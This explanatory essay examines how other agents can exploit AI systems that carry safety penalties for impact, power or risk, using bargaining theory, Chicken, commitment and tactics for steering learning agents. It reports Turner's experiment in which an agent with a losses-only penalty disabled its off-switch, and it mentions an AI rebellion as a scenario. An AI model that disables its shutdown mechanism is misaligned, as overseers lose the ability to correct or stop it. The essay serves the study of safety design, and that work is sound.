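# How other agents can exploit an AI that carries a safety penalty

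## What a safety penalty is and how a co-player could use it

A safety penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward to make the agent careful. The rest of the reward covers the agent's job, such as carrying parcels across a warehouse. The penalty covers what the designers could not list in advance: damage along the way (impact), control that the agent might gain (power), and gambles that might end badly (risk). An agent whose reward includes such a term is a penalized agent.

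Researchers developed the early impact penalties in small simulated worlds where nobody adapts to the penalties. Outside such worlds, agents share roads, markets and workplaces with co-players, human or machine, whose choices affect the agents' results. A co-player may notice that one agent always gives way, or goes to great lengths to keep things as they are. The co-player exploits that agent if it changes its own behaviour in response and gains at the agent's expense.

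### The penalized objective

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state s of its environment, takes an action a, receives a number called reward, and gradually learns the behaviour that collects the most reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, gave a general form that covers most proposals for impact penalties:

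total reward = R(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here R(s) is the task reward that the designer specified for state s, b is the baseline state, and d measures how far the actual state is from b. The penalty weight λ (lambda) is a non-negative number that sets how much each unit of d counts against the reward. The penalty has no effect at λ = 0, and at a large enough λ the agent does better by doing nothing than by doing its task. Penalties on power and risk have the same form, with a different quantity in place of d.

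Designers can weight a penalty for damage instead of banning damage outright, so that the agent can still do worthwhile tasks that require some. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a vase and an omelette. An agent crossing a room can avoid breaking a vase in its path by taking slightly longer, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible acts would rule out the omelette however large the reward. With a suitable weight, the penalty for breaking the vase exceeds the small gain from the shortcut, while the large gain from the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs. The weight therefore determines how much reward is enough for the agent to accept a given amount of damage, and another party can work out that amount.

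### Impact, measured from a baseline

The obvious baseline is the world's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues showed a problem with this choice using a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. Once the customer eats the dish, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent is penalized for a change it didn't cause. Under two of the three deviation measures tested, agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt.

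The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the penalty disappears. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work. If the agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt that would otherwise smash it, the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step, because the vase is broken in the do-nothing world. Krakovna and colleagues found agents that collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A refinement called stepwise inaction removes this incentive by comparing the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that one step. With either baseline, the designer has to assume that doing nothing is harmless. That is usually true for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that for a car on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash.

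The deviation measure is a separate choice. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, counts lost options:

d(s, b) = average over all states x of max( reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0 )

reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent is already in state x, falls as x gets further away, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. In the version that ignores distance, a move that cuts off four of ten formerly reachable states gets a penalty of 0.4. Breaking a hundred vases gets a larger penalty than breaking one. The penalty was designed to make this distinction because checking only whether the agent can return to the baseline gives the same result for both.

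Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, defined it through a set of auxiliary goals that the agent has no orders to pursue. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on that goal if it took action a now and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up the changes:

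Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |

The agent then receives its task reward minus λ times this penalty divided by a scaling term, such as the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, do nothing).

In an example with invented numbers and no other agents, a robot must get past a crate. Pushing it into a corner is quickest and earns a task reward of 1.00, while pushing it aside takes longer and earns 0.95. The robot has two auxiliary goals, worth 8 and 2 if it does nothing. With the crate stuck in the corner, they are worth 0 and 3, so the penalty is 8 + 1 = 9. With the crate moved aside, they are worth 7 and 2, so the penalty is 1. If the scaling term is 10 and λ is 0.5, the corner scores 1.00 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and the longer way scores 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.90. The robot takes the longer way, as it would at any λ above about 0.06.

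The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner generated them at random, and in his grid-worlds five were enough to produce careful behaviour. In these experiments, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. No auxiliary goal can be attained after the episode ends, so the scaled penalty for finishing is exactly 1. Finishing is therefore worth 1 − λ, or 0.33 at his default λ of 0.67, and above λ = 1 the agent never finishes. Anyone who knows λ can work out how small an extra penalty would make the agent abandon its task.

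### Power

Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes a model by Turner and colleagues in which power is the ability to reach valuable states in the future. A power penalty penalizes the agent for gaining that ability. Designers can calculate it from the same Q-values by adding up, across many goals, how much better placed the agent is to pursue each one than if it had done nothing. A machine told to make paperclips would receive a small penalty for improving its production line and a large one for buying up every factory in the region, because owning the factories would help with almost any goal. Some designs also penalize changes in other agents' power.

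Attainable utility preservation already includes a kind of power penalty, because the absolute value in its formula counts gains in the agent's ability to pursue other goals as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone does not penalize disabling it. When Turner tested this, the agent with the losses-only penalty disabled the switch and the agent with the full penalty did not.

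The calculation has to look far enough ahead, though. Turner considers an agent that has two time steps to disable the switch, with "stay on" as the only auxiliary goal. At a discount factor of 0.996, which makes each later step count slightly less, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 on that goal. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. Turner's remedy was to simulate several steps of inaction before comparing.

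Researchers disagree about how much a power penalty helps. Turner proved that, in a range of settings, most reward functions favour keeping options open, and he takes this as a warning about advanced AI. Thorstad replies that even if power helps with most goals, agents may not pursue it at everyone else's expense, because they usually have several goals and weigh them against each other. If he is right, a designer has less reason to accept any losses to co-players that the penalty causes.

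### Risk

Risk aversion means valuing a gamble at less than its average payoff. It is usually represented by a concave utility function, a curve that keeps rising but flattens, so that a second $50 adds less utility than the first. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse and gives the example of an AI that prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The authors hope that a misaligned AI of this kind would accept modest wages rather than gamble on a rebellion.

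Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) quantify the example in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, using the utility function u(x) = −e^(−αx) with α = 0.01 per dollar. For the even chance of $100, the average of e^(−0.01x) is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 = 0.684. The sure sum that the agent values equally, called the certainty equivalent, is −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. The gamble's average is $50, so the agent would give up about $12 to avoid the uncertainty. The team then trained open-weight language models to behave like this by describing a risk-averse character to them. The training worked more readily in Google's Gemma models than in Alibaba's Qwen models. But one Gemma model came out too cautious on every test item near the intended threshold, so designers cannot yet count on getting the degree of caution they asked for.

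Worst-case weighting is a cruder method. The agent values a gamble at its average minus λ times the gap between the average and the worst outcome. At λ = 0.2 the same coin flip is worth 50 − 0.2 × 50 = $40, and at λ = 1 only the worst outcome counts. The two methods give similar values here, but very different ones when there is a remote chance of disaster. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,000 lowers the gamble's value from $38 to about $35 under the concave function, but from $40 to about −$160 under worst-case weighting, because the disaster's probability barely affects the second calculation. A co-player can therefore strongly influence an agent that uses worst-case weighting just by making an unlikely catastrophe possible.

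When the uncertainty is about what co-players will do, the aversion is called strategic.

### What the other player does about it

In game theory, a best response is the choice that gives a player the best result, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing only its own choice.

Take two warehouse robots from different firms that meet in a narrow aisle. Each can push on or slow down. If both push on they jam. If both slow down they squeeze past each other. If only one slows down, the other gets through quickly. A payoff table lists the results, with the agent's score first and the co-player's second:

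| | Co-player pushes on | Co-player slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pushes on | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Agent slows down | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Each robot does best to slow down if the other pushes on (1 rather than 0) and to push on if the other slows down (3 rather than 2). So there are two equilibria, in each of which one robot pushes on and the other slows down. The table doesn't determine which robot gets the higher payoff.

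Now suppose a penalty takes 3 points off the agent's score whenever it pushes on, because a loaded robot at speed may knock things over. Pushing on then scores −3 or 0 and slowing down scores 1 or 2, so the agent slows down whatever the co-player does. The co-player's best response is to push on. The only equilibrium left is the one that favours the co-player. It also avoids the jams that an unpenalized pair could easily run into.

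The simplest way to exploit the agent is to press it to yield. The co-player takes a firm line and leaves the agent to choose between giving way and a conflict that its own objective penalizes heavily. Forethought considers a milder version of this tactic, in which outsiders lure a risk-averse AI away with modest payments. It answers that such an AI gives more weight to an offer's credibility than to its size. With α = 0.01, the AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 from the developer to a 50% chance of the entire universe from a stranger. This answer is reasonable as long as the AI trusts its developer more, but it barely addresses threats. An outsider with a credible threat benefits from the same arithmetic and may not need to make a large one.

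A co-player can also free-ride, contributing less to a shared result because the agent will make up the difference. A penalty encourages this when it makes failure look worse to the agent than to its partner, so the agent does extra work to be safe. Agents without any penalty free-ride as well. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports that agents trained in the standard way, towards a Nash equilibrium, tended to learn to free-ride. It also proves that free-riding shrinks at equilibrium as the players' strategic risk aversion grows, but that result is about caution on both sides, and a safety penalty may make only one side cautious.

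The remaining route is to trigger the penalty on purpose, or threaten to. In the sushi restaurant example, if other people's changes count against the agent, a co-player can begin an irreversible change and leave the agent to stop it, or offer to refrain in return for a concession. Leaving other people's changes out of the penalty creates a different problem. *Towards a New Impact Measure* explains that an agent penalized for everyone's effects has an incentive to stop others from acting (clinginess), while one penalized only for its own has an incentive to let others do the damage (scapegoating). Lindner and colleagues add that where small actions have large and chaotic consequences, a penalized agent either does nothing or needs a λ so low that the penalty protects little. They had things like the weather in mind, but a co-player could deliberately produce the same conditions by reacting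 violently to everything the agent does.

### What the co-player knows, and what the designer minds

In the aisle, the co-player benefits from pushing on only if the robot slows down. Suppose the co-player cannot tell whether it has met a penalized robot, which always slows down, or a reckless one, which never does. If p is the chance that the robot is penalized, the co-player's expected payoff is 3p for pushing on and 2p + (1 − p) for slowing down. Pushing on is better once p exceeds one half. Below that, the risk of meeting a reckless robot protects the penalized one from exploitation. A recognizable logo on the penalized robot would remove this protection by letting the co-player identify it.

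A co-player may already be able to learn a language model's risk aversion from published documents. Forethought suggests that companies write the desired risk aversion into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs. A co-player can also test the model. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between sure payments and even-odds gambles. For a gamble with an average payoff of 10 tokens, GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent (the sure payment it treated as equal to the gamble) of 7.57 tokens. GPT-5.6's was 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral under the paper's method. Most of the newest models were close to risk-neutral, but Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

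So an outsider can tell which models are careful, but predicting their choices closely is harder. Opus 5's certainty equivalent changed by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether it got the questions all at once or one at a time, while those of three rival models did not change. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that a model's choices between lotteries may not predict how it acts as an agent.

A penalized agent that earns less has not necessarily been defeated. Turner suggests reading λ, loosely, as the designer's doubt about whether the task reward is right, in which case some of the lost reward was never worth having. But the penalty itself can cause a real loss, even when no co-player is exploiting the agent. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applied this type of penalty to language-model agents in a text adventure. Average reward was 54 with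 no penalty and did not fall under the loosest limit on ethical violations, but it dropped to 49 and then 39.5 as the limit tightened. These averages are rough because each setting had only ten runs.

In the aisle example, the agent's loss has two parts. Against a co-player that slows down, an unpenalized agent could get 3 points of task reward, while the penalized agent gets 2. The penalty itself causes this one-point loss, which a designer who wanted slow robots chose to accept. If the co-player has learned about the penalty and pushes on, the penalized agent gets only 1 point. This further loss is exploitation, and the co-player gains exactly the point that the agent loses, so whether it matters depends on who the co-player is. A firm would presumably mind losing the point to a competitor's robot, but might not mind at all if it went to a warehouse worker in a hurry.

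## Theory: bargaining with an agent that fears a failed deal

Each robot in the aisle had only two moves, but parties that can negotiate can split the gains from cooperating in any proportion. A cautious agent then risks losing part of its share. Bargaining theory predicts the shares from how much each side values the possible deals and what each side gets if there is no deal, which is called its disagreement point.

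### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people should expect to gain from a chance to cooperate. He assumed they are equally skilled at bargaining and fully know each other's preferences. Each prefers whichever gamble gives them the higher expected utility. Nash set the utility of no deal at zero for both people, so any utility above zero is a gain from the deal.

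He then listed conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. No other available deal should be better for both. If the situation is symmetric, both should gain equally. Ruling out deals that the two would not have chosen anyway should not change the choice. And because the units of utility are arbitrary, rescaling one person's utility should make no difference. Only one rule meets all these conditions, which is to pick the deal with the largest product of gains:

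maximize (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two utilities from the deal and d₁ and d₂ are the utilities at the disagreement point.

To prove this, we rescale the utilities so that the deal with the largest product gives each person a gain of exactly 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that deal, and the original deal otherwise, would have a product above the maximum of 1. So all the available deals fit inside a large square that treats the two people alike and has one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. If every point in the square were available, symmetry and efficiency would make (1, 1) the solution. Removing the unavailable points should not change the choice, so (1, 1) is also the solution to the original problem.

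In Nash's own example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60, and no other swap gives a higher product. Bill's units and Jack's are not comparable, so these figures don't show that Bill did better. When the two can pay each other in money and each one's utility is proportional to the amount, the rule gives them equal profits.

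### What risk aversion costs

Suppose an agent and a co-player are dividing 1 unit of money. The agent gets x, the co-player gets 1 − x, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If each values money in proportion to the amount, the product of their shares, x(1 − x), is largest at x = 1/2.

Now give the agent the utility function x^a, with a between 0 and 1. A lower a means more risk aversion. At a = 1/2, for example, the agent values a coin flip between everything and nothing the same as a certain quarter. The product is now x^a × (1 − x). Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

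a/x = 1/(1 − x), so x = a/(1 + a)

When a falls from 1 to 1/2, the agent's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the co-player's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the co-player has not changed.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under Nash's rule, any opponent gets more when a more risk-averse bargainer replaces a less risk-averse one. They proved the same for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an alternative to Nash's rule that gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible utility gain. Under that solution, the agent with a = 1/2 gets 0.38.

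The equation a/x = 1/(1 − x) also explains the co-player's advantage. Each side measures how much risk of breakdown a player would accept for a slightly larger share. At an equal split with a = 1/2, the agent would accept about a 1% risk of losing the deal to get another hundredth of the money. The co-player would accept about 2%, so it can hold out for a larger share. At x = 1/3, both would accept the same risk. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) describes a similar definition of Nash's solution, in which if one player would run a given risk of breakdown to get a different deal, the other would run the same risk to keep the current one.

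With other utility functions, the agent's loss depends on how much money is at stake. For example, if the agent has the exponential utility function that Dhoot and colleagues used, with α = 0.01 per dollar, and its co-player is risk-neutral, Nash's rule gives the agent about $44 out of $100, $218 out of $1,000 and $457 out of $10,000. An agent that looks only slightly weak in small negotiations could therefore give away almost everything in a large one.

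### The risks that matter

The theorem compares two bargainers, one of whom is more averse to every possible risk. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that its conclusion can fail if the comparison leaves out even a few of the worst outcomes.

One of their examples is a player who badly wants a deal but hardly cares which one. In one version, the first tenth of the money provides 90% of the player's maximum utility, and the rest adds the remaining 10% at a constant rate. This player is risk-neutral about gambles between shares above a tenth. But against a risk-neutral co-player it gets only a tenth, because beyond that share it has almost nothing to gain by risking breakdown. The agent with a = 1/2 is more averse to every gamble between shares above a tenth, yet it gets a third.

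So what matters in bargaining is an agent's attitude to gambles that include no deal, or a deal barely better than none. Asking a model to choose between larger and smaller payments could easily miss this attitude. This is a problem for safety penalties because designers often want an agent to tolerate ordinary variation but be very averse to the worst outcomes. If the agent counts a failed negotiation among the worst outcomes, it will bargain like the desperate player.

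### Where the penalty lands

A safety penalty can also change the agent's share without changing its attitude to risk. Go back to the case where both sides value money proportionally, and suppose that the agent's objective subtracts 0.4 if the talks break down. This could happen if breakdown would set off some change in the world that the penalty covers. The agent's disagreement point is now −0.4, so Nash's rule maximizes

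(x + 0.4)(1 − x)

and the agent gets 0.3. It accepts less because it has more to lose without a deal. At a penalty of 1 it would let the co-player have everything.

Now suppose that the same penalty applies to making the deal, perhaps because carrying it out disturbs something. Walking away costs the agent nothing, and its gain from a deal is x − 0.4. The rule maximizes

(x − 0.4)(1 − x)

and the agent gets 0.7. After the penalty it keeps a gain of 0.3, the same as the co-player's. The joint gain has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, and if the penalty were above 1 there would be no deal that both sides preferred to walking away.

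The penalty could also grow with the agent's share, as a penalty on acquiring resources might. If the penalty is 0.4 per unit, the agent's gain from a share x is 0.6x. This only rescales its gain, so the agent still gets half. Volij and Winter illustrate the same point with two players dividing 50 poker chips. If the value of each chip to one player rises from one cent to two, Nash's rule still divides the chips the same way.

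| Penalty | Agent's share | Co-player's share | Agent's score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 if talks break down | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 if there is a deal | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 per unit of the agent's share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The agent scores 0.3 in all three penalized cases, so a designer who looked only at its score could not tell the cases apart, even though the co-player's share ranges from 0.3 to 0.7.

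The agent's bargaining position therefore depends heavily on the baseline. With an inaction baseline, refusing a deal and doing nothing carries no penalty, so any penalty falls on the deal and makes the agent a tougher negotiator. With a starting-state baseline, a co-player that would change the world if talks failed can make the agent incur the penalty when there is no deal. If the agent incurs the same penalty with or without a deal, the penalty cancels out and the agent gets half.

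A co-player would like the agent to incur its safety penalty if bargaining fails. Nash's 1950 model excludes attempts to arrange this, because neither person in it can affect the other without consent. Outside the model, a co-player can threaten to cause the change that triggers the penalty, but the threat helps only if the agent believes the co-player is committed to carrying it out.

### Deals that can go wrong

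The theorem also assumes that the parties know what they will get once they agree. Many real agreements are riskier, such as a contract to run a machine that might injure someone. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that risk aversion can be an advantage when a deal might leave a player worse off than no deal, because a more risk-averse player needs better terms before it will agree.

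Suppose a deal succeeds with probability 0.9, and the agent and the co-player then divide 1 unit of money as agreed, with the agent getting a share x. Otherwise the agent pays 1 in damages and the co-player gets nothing. If both are risk-neutral, the agent's expected gain is 0.9x − 0.1 and the co-player's is 0.9(1 − x). Nash's rule gives the agent a share of 0.56, which partly compensates it for the possible damages.

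If the agent counts every unit of loss three times, a simple kind of risk aversion, its gain falls to 0.9x − 0.3 and its share rises to 0.67. The same agent would get the usual half in a deal with no possible losses, so this much caution does not hurt it in either case. But if it counted losses nine times, its gain would be 0.9x − 0.9, which is never positive, and it would refuse every deal.

*Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, 1988) found laboratory support for both the general rule and this exception, though the effects may be modest. The exception may matter more than the rule for a penalized agent, since designers add safety penalties mainly for work that can cause harm. An agent that worries about harm from the work has a reason to ask for better terms, but it loses this advantage if it worries even more about what happens when the talks fail.

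### Adding a real chance of breakdown

Risk aversion is an odd explanation for Nash's result, because the players always agree, and risk-averse players agree on a fixed division with no lottery in it. Volij and Winter object that the outcome therefore contains no risk to be averse to. Roth called the missing element strategic risk, but Volij and Winter point out that the model contains no probabilities for what the other player will do. A curved utility function may simply mean that each extra dollar is worth less to a player than the last, not that the player dislikes uncertainty.

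To separate the two, Volij and Winter used a theory by Yaari in which people value money in proportion to its amount and are risk-averse because they give less weight to the chances of good outcomes. Under Nash's rule, two such players split the money equally, however risk-averse they are. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case also still gets half, because a certain payment's average and worst outcomes are the same, so the agent values it in full.

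This protection disappears when the talks can fail. In Volij and Winter's game, the players take turns making offers, and each rejection carries a fixed chance of ending the talks with nothing for either side. A player that treats a probability p as if it were p² behaves exactly like the agent with a = 1/2. As the chance of breakdown per round approaches zero, this player's share against a risk-neutral co-player approaches one third. An agent with worst-case weighting concedes even more readily. At λ = 0.2 it would accept 0.4 for certain rather than run a one-in-a-thousand risk of breakdown for 0.5, because it values that gamble at only 0.3996.

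In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), the chance of breakdown depends on how tough each player chooses to be. A player's share is its own toughness divided by the total, and the probability of breakdown is the total divided by 12. Two risk-neutral players both choose 3, so they reach a deal only half the time and split the money equally when they do. Neither gains by being tougher than the other, because the player with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown.

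Rasmusen then gives the players exponential utility functions and solves for their toughness numerically. The averages in the last two columns below follow from his figures and count a breakdown as zero. A player with a risk aversion of 0.01 is practically risk-neutral.

| Risk aversion (agent, co-player) | Toughness (agent, co-player) | Chance of breakdown | Agent's share of a deal | Agent's average | Co-player's average |
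|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01 | 3.00, 3.00 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2, 0.01 | 2.33, 2.95 | 44% | 44% | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 5, 0.01 | 1.64, 2.79 | 37% | 37% | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 5, 5 | 1.10, 1.10 | 18% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.41 |

(Rasmusen's table prints the 37% share as 23%, but this looks like a slip, since it doesn't match the toughness levels beside it.)

The cautious agent gets a smaller share of the deal, as in Nash's model, but its share falls less. With the same utility functions, Nash's rule would give it about 40% at a risk aversion of 2 and 30% at 5. Its average payoff hardly falls, because its caution makes deals more likely. The co-player gets most of the benefit of that caution, and two cautious players both do much better than two bold ones.

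These averages depend on how often negotiations between risk-neutral players fail, though. Half fail in this model only because of the breakdown formula Rasmusen chose for the example. He also gives a version in which about 17% fail, and others in which hardly any do. Caution can't prevent many failures in those versions, so the agent would probably lose more by taking a smaller share.

### When it pays to look cautious

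In some models, risk aversion helps a bargainer even though the deal itself carries no risk. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* finds such cases when players take turns making offers and prefer to get the money sooner. Its result contradicts an earlier theorem by Roth and does not depend on either player having private information.

Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* describes two people who could start producing something together, but each demands more than half of the output. Production can't begin until one of them gives in, and both lose output while they wait. They come from two separate populations, and neither knows how risk-averse the other is. In the equilibrium that Osborne considers most robust, the more risk-averse people give in earlier.

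If some members of the second population become more risk-averse, their opponents in the first population should benefit according to Nash's model. But in Osborne's model, the less risk-averse opponents do worse and the others do no better. In equilibrium, the newly cautious people must be willing to wait over some stretch of time, and they will now do so only if the first population gives in sooner on average. The second population as a whole can then hold out for longer. When Osborne let people choose their opening demands, he found that the less risk-averse could gain by pretending to be more risk-averse.

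This equilibrium requires each side to adjust its timing so that the other is exactly indifferent between waiting and giving in. Real negotiators, or AI agents that learn by trial and error, may not settle into such a pattern. The result also reverses when everyone comes from a single population, because an increase in opponents' risk aversion then makes the bolder individuals better off. With two populations, the bolder members of the group that has become more cautious also gain. A penalized agent that really is cautious would not share that gain, though an unpenalized agent that opponents mistook for a penalized one might.

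## Theory: commitment and the player who cannot afford a collision

Osborne's two producers lose a little output for every day that neither gives in. Two cars driving towards a single-lane bridge from opposite ends can't wait each other out like that, because they crash if neither yields. Game theorists call this Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A safety penalty can make the crash look worse to one of the players. Whether this weakens that player depends largely on whether anyone can commit, that is, bind themselves to a course of action in a way that others can see and believe.

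### How much doubt makes an agent yield

Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the agent's score first:

| | Co-player goes | Co-player yields |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes | −10, −10 | 1, −1 |
| Agent yields | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

As in the warehouse aisle, the game has two equilibria in which one player goes and the other yields. But here the penalty applies only to collisions, not to every attempt to go first, so the agent still prefers to go if it is confident enough that the co-player will yield.

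Let q be the chance that the co-player goes, and let C be the agent's collision cost. Going is worth (1 − q) − qC to the agent on average, and yielding is worth −q. Going is therefore better when

(1 − q) − qC > −q, so q < 1/C

At C = 10, the agent yields if it thinks the co-player is more than 10% likely to go. If a safety penalty subtracts another 90 points for a collision, C rises to 100 and the agent yields at anything above 1%. A co-player that wants to go first then has to create only a tenth as much doubt about whether it will yield, and braking slightly late might be enough.

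### An equilibrium in which the penalty helps

Chicken has a third equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. The agent will randomize only if going and yielding are equally good for it, so the co-player must go with probability 1/C, where C is the agent's loss from a collision. Likewise, the agent's probability of going depends only on the co-player's loss from a collision.

Without the penalty, both players go 10% of the time, they crash in 1% of meetings, and each loses 0.1 points per meeting on average. With the penalty, the agent still goes 10% of the time, but the co-player goes only 1% of the time, so crashes fall to 0.1% of meetings. The co-player's average stays at −0.1, while the agent's average, not counting the penalty, rises to 0.08.

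This prediction is strange because the co-player becomes more careful although its own payoffs haven't changed. It does so only because the agent would otherwise always yield, which the co-player would like. Suppose the co-player still goes 10% of the time out of habit. The penalized agent yields every time, the co-player notices, and soon it goes every time. When two separate populations adapt to each other in this game, small departures from the random equilibrium grow until one population always goes and the other always yields. A penalized population is more likely to end up yielding because even a small chance that the other player will go is enough to make its members yield.

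Real road users may not play the random equilibrium. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, found that drivers and pedestrians did not behave in line with the Nash equilibrium.

This equilibrium exists only while each player is unsure what the other will do, so a visible commitment rules it out. If the agent can see that the co-player is certain to go, then q = 1 and the agent yields whenever C is above 1.

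### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling made commitment central to the theory of bargaining. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls coming up with the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a game theory book he hadn't read. He argued that a bargainer can gain strength by giving up options, because "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". The standard example in the game of Chicken is a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. This driver can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a collision. This works only if the other driver sees it in time and can still swerve.

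Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* describes pedestrians who cross busy streets against the lights and deter trucks by walking in front of them. A collision would hurt the pedestrian much more than the truck, but once the pedestrian is in the road, only the driver can prevent it.

The player who commits first is the Stackelberg leader. The Stackelberg value is the highest average payoff a leader can get when the other player responds as well as possible. In the table above, the leader does best by committing to go, which gives the leader a payoff of 1, the highest in the game.

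In theory, a penalized agent could commit first and win without a crash, so the penalty would never apply. But it would have to be nearly certain that the co-player had noticed the commitment. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the co-player hasn't noticed and also goes. Committing is then worth 0.98 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78 to an unpenalized agent, but 0.98 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02 to the penalized agent, which is worse than the −1 it would get by giving in.

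### Building a reputation

A player who meets many opponents can commit by building a record of its past moves. In 1989 Fudenberg and Levine analysed a player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows what happened before. Fudenberg and Levine proved that if the opponents think there is some chance, however small, that this player is a type that always makes the Stackelberg leader's move, a sufficiently patient player gets close to the Stackelberg value in every equilibrium. It can do this just by making that move every time, because its opponents eventually come to expect it.

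To apply this to Chicken, suppose a co-player meets a series of agents that share their records and start with a 1 in 2,000 suspicion that it always goes. An agent goes only if it puts the chance of the co-player going at 1/C or less. If the co-player then goes, Bayes' rule divides the suspicion by that chance, so the suspicion grows at least C-fold. At C = 10, it rises to at least 1 in 200, then 1 in 20, then 1 in 2, so the agents yield after three crashes at most. At C = 100, one crash raises it to at least 1 in 20, above the 1% at which they yield. The penalty therefore lets the co-player build a reputation for toughness with fewer crashes, and it needs at most 10 later wins to make up for them, instead of 30.

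On a road, however, a company with thousands of cars may be the patient player, while each pedestrian cares only about the current crossing. The theorem would then favour the company, provided pedestrians thought its cars might never yield. Once a safety penalty is published and everyone believes it, pedestrians rule this out, and the company can't build a reputation for toughness, though it would probably never have wanted to hurt people to get one.

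### Steering agents that learn

Some agents form no beliefs about an opponent's type and just repeat what has worked, so a co-player can exploit them by controlling what works. For example, a simple learner might go as long as the co-player has gone in less than 1/C of their past meetings. If the co-player yields 100 times and then goes every time, the learner gives in after 12 crashes at C = 10 and after two at C = 100.

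More general results cover no-regret learners, whose average payoff over many rounds is about as good as any single action would have given them. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that, under mild assumptions, a player can always get at least the Stackelberg value against such a learner. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) explains that the player can do this by playing the leader's strategy every round.

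Deng and colleagues showed that the other player can sometimes get more than the Stackelberg value if the learner has more than two actions and mostly picks the one with the best record so far. A stricter kind of learner, one that could not have done better by replacing every use of one action with another, prevents this. But being stricter doesn't help the learner in Chicken, where the Stackelberg value is already the other player's highest payoff.

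Steering has limits in other games. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which a strategist facing two learners gets less than the Stackelberg value. A strategist that doesn't know its best commitment may also need a very long time to find it. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which, against some learners, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of actions. But in two-player Chicken, the best commitment is obvious from the start.

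Q-learning agents keep a running estimate of what each action is worth and usually take the one with the highest estimate. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) tested how far an opponent could exploit them if it knew the payoffs and the learning algorithm and saw every move. This information lets the opponent track the learner's estimates exactly and plan how to change them. The test used the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two Q-learners cooperated 95% of the time. When a strategist replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60% and the strategist's average payoff rose from 0.104 to 0.205, because the strategist got the learner to keep cooperating while it defected.

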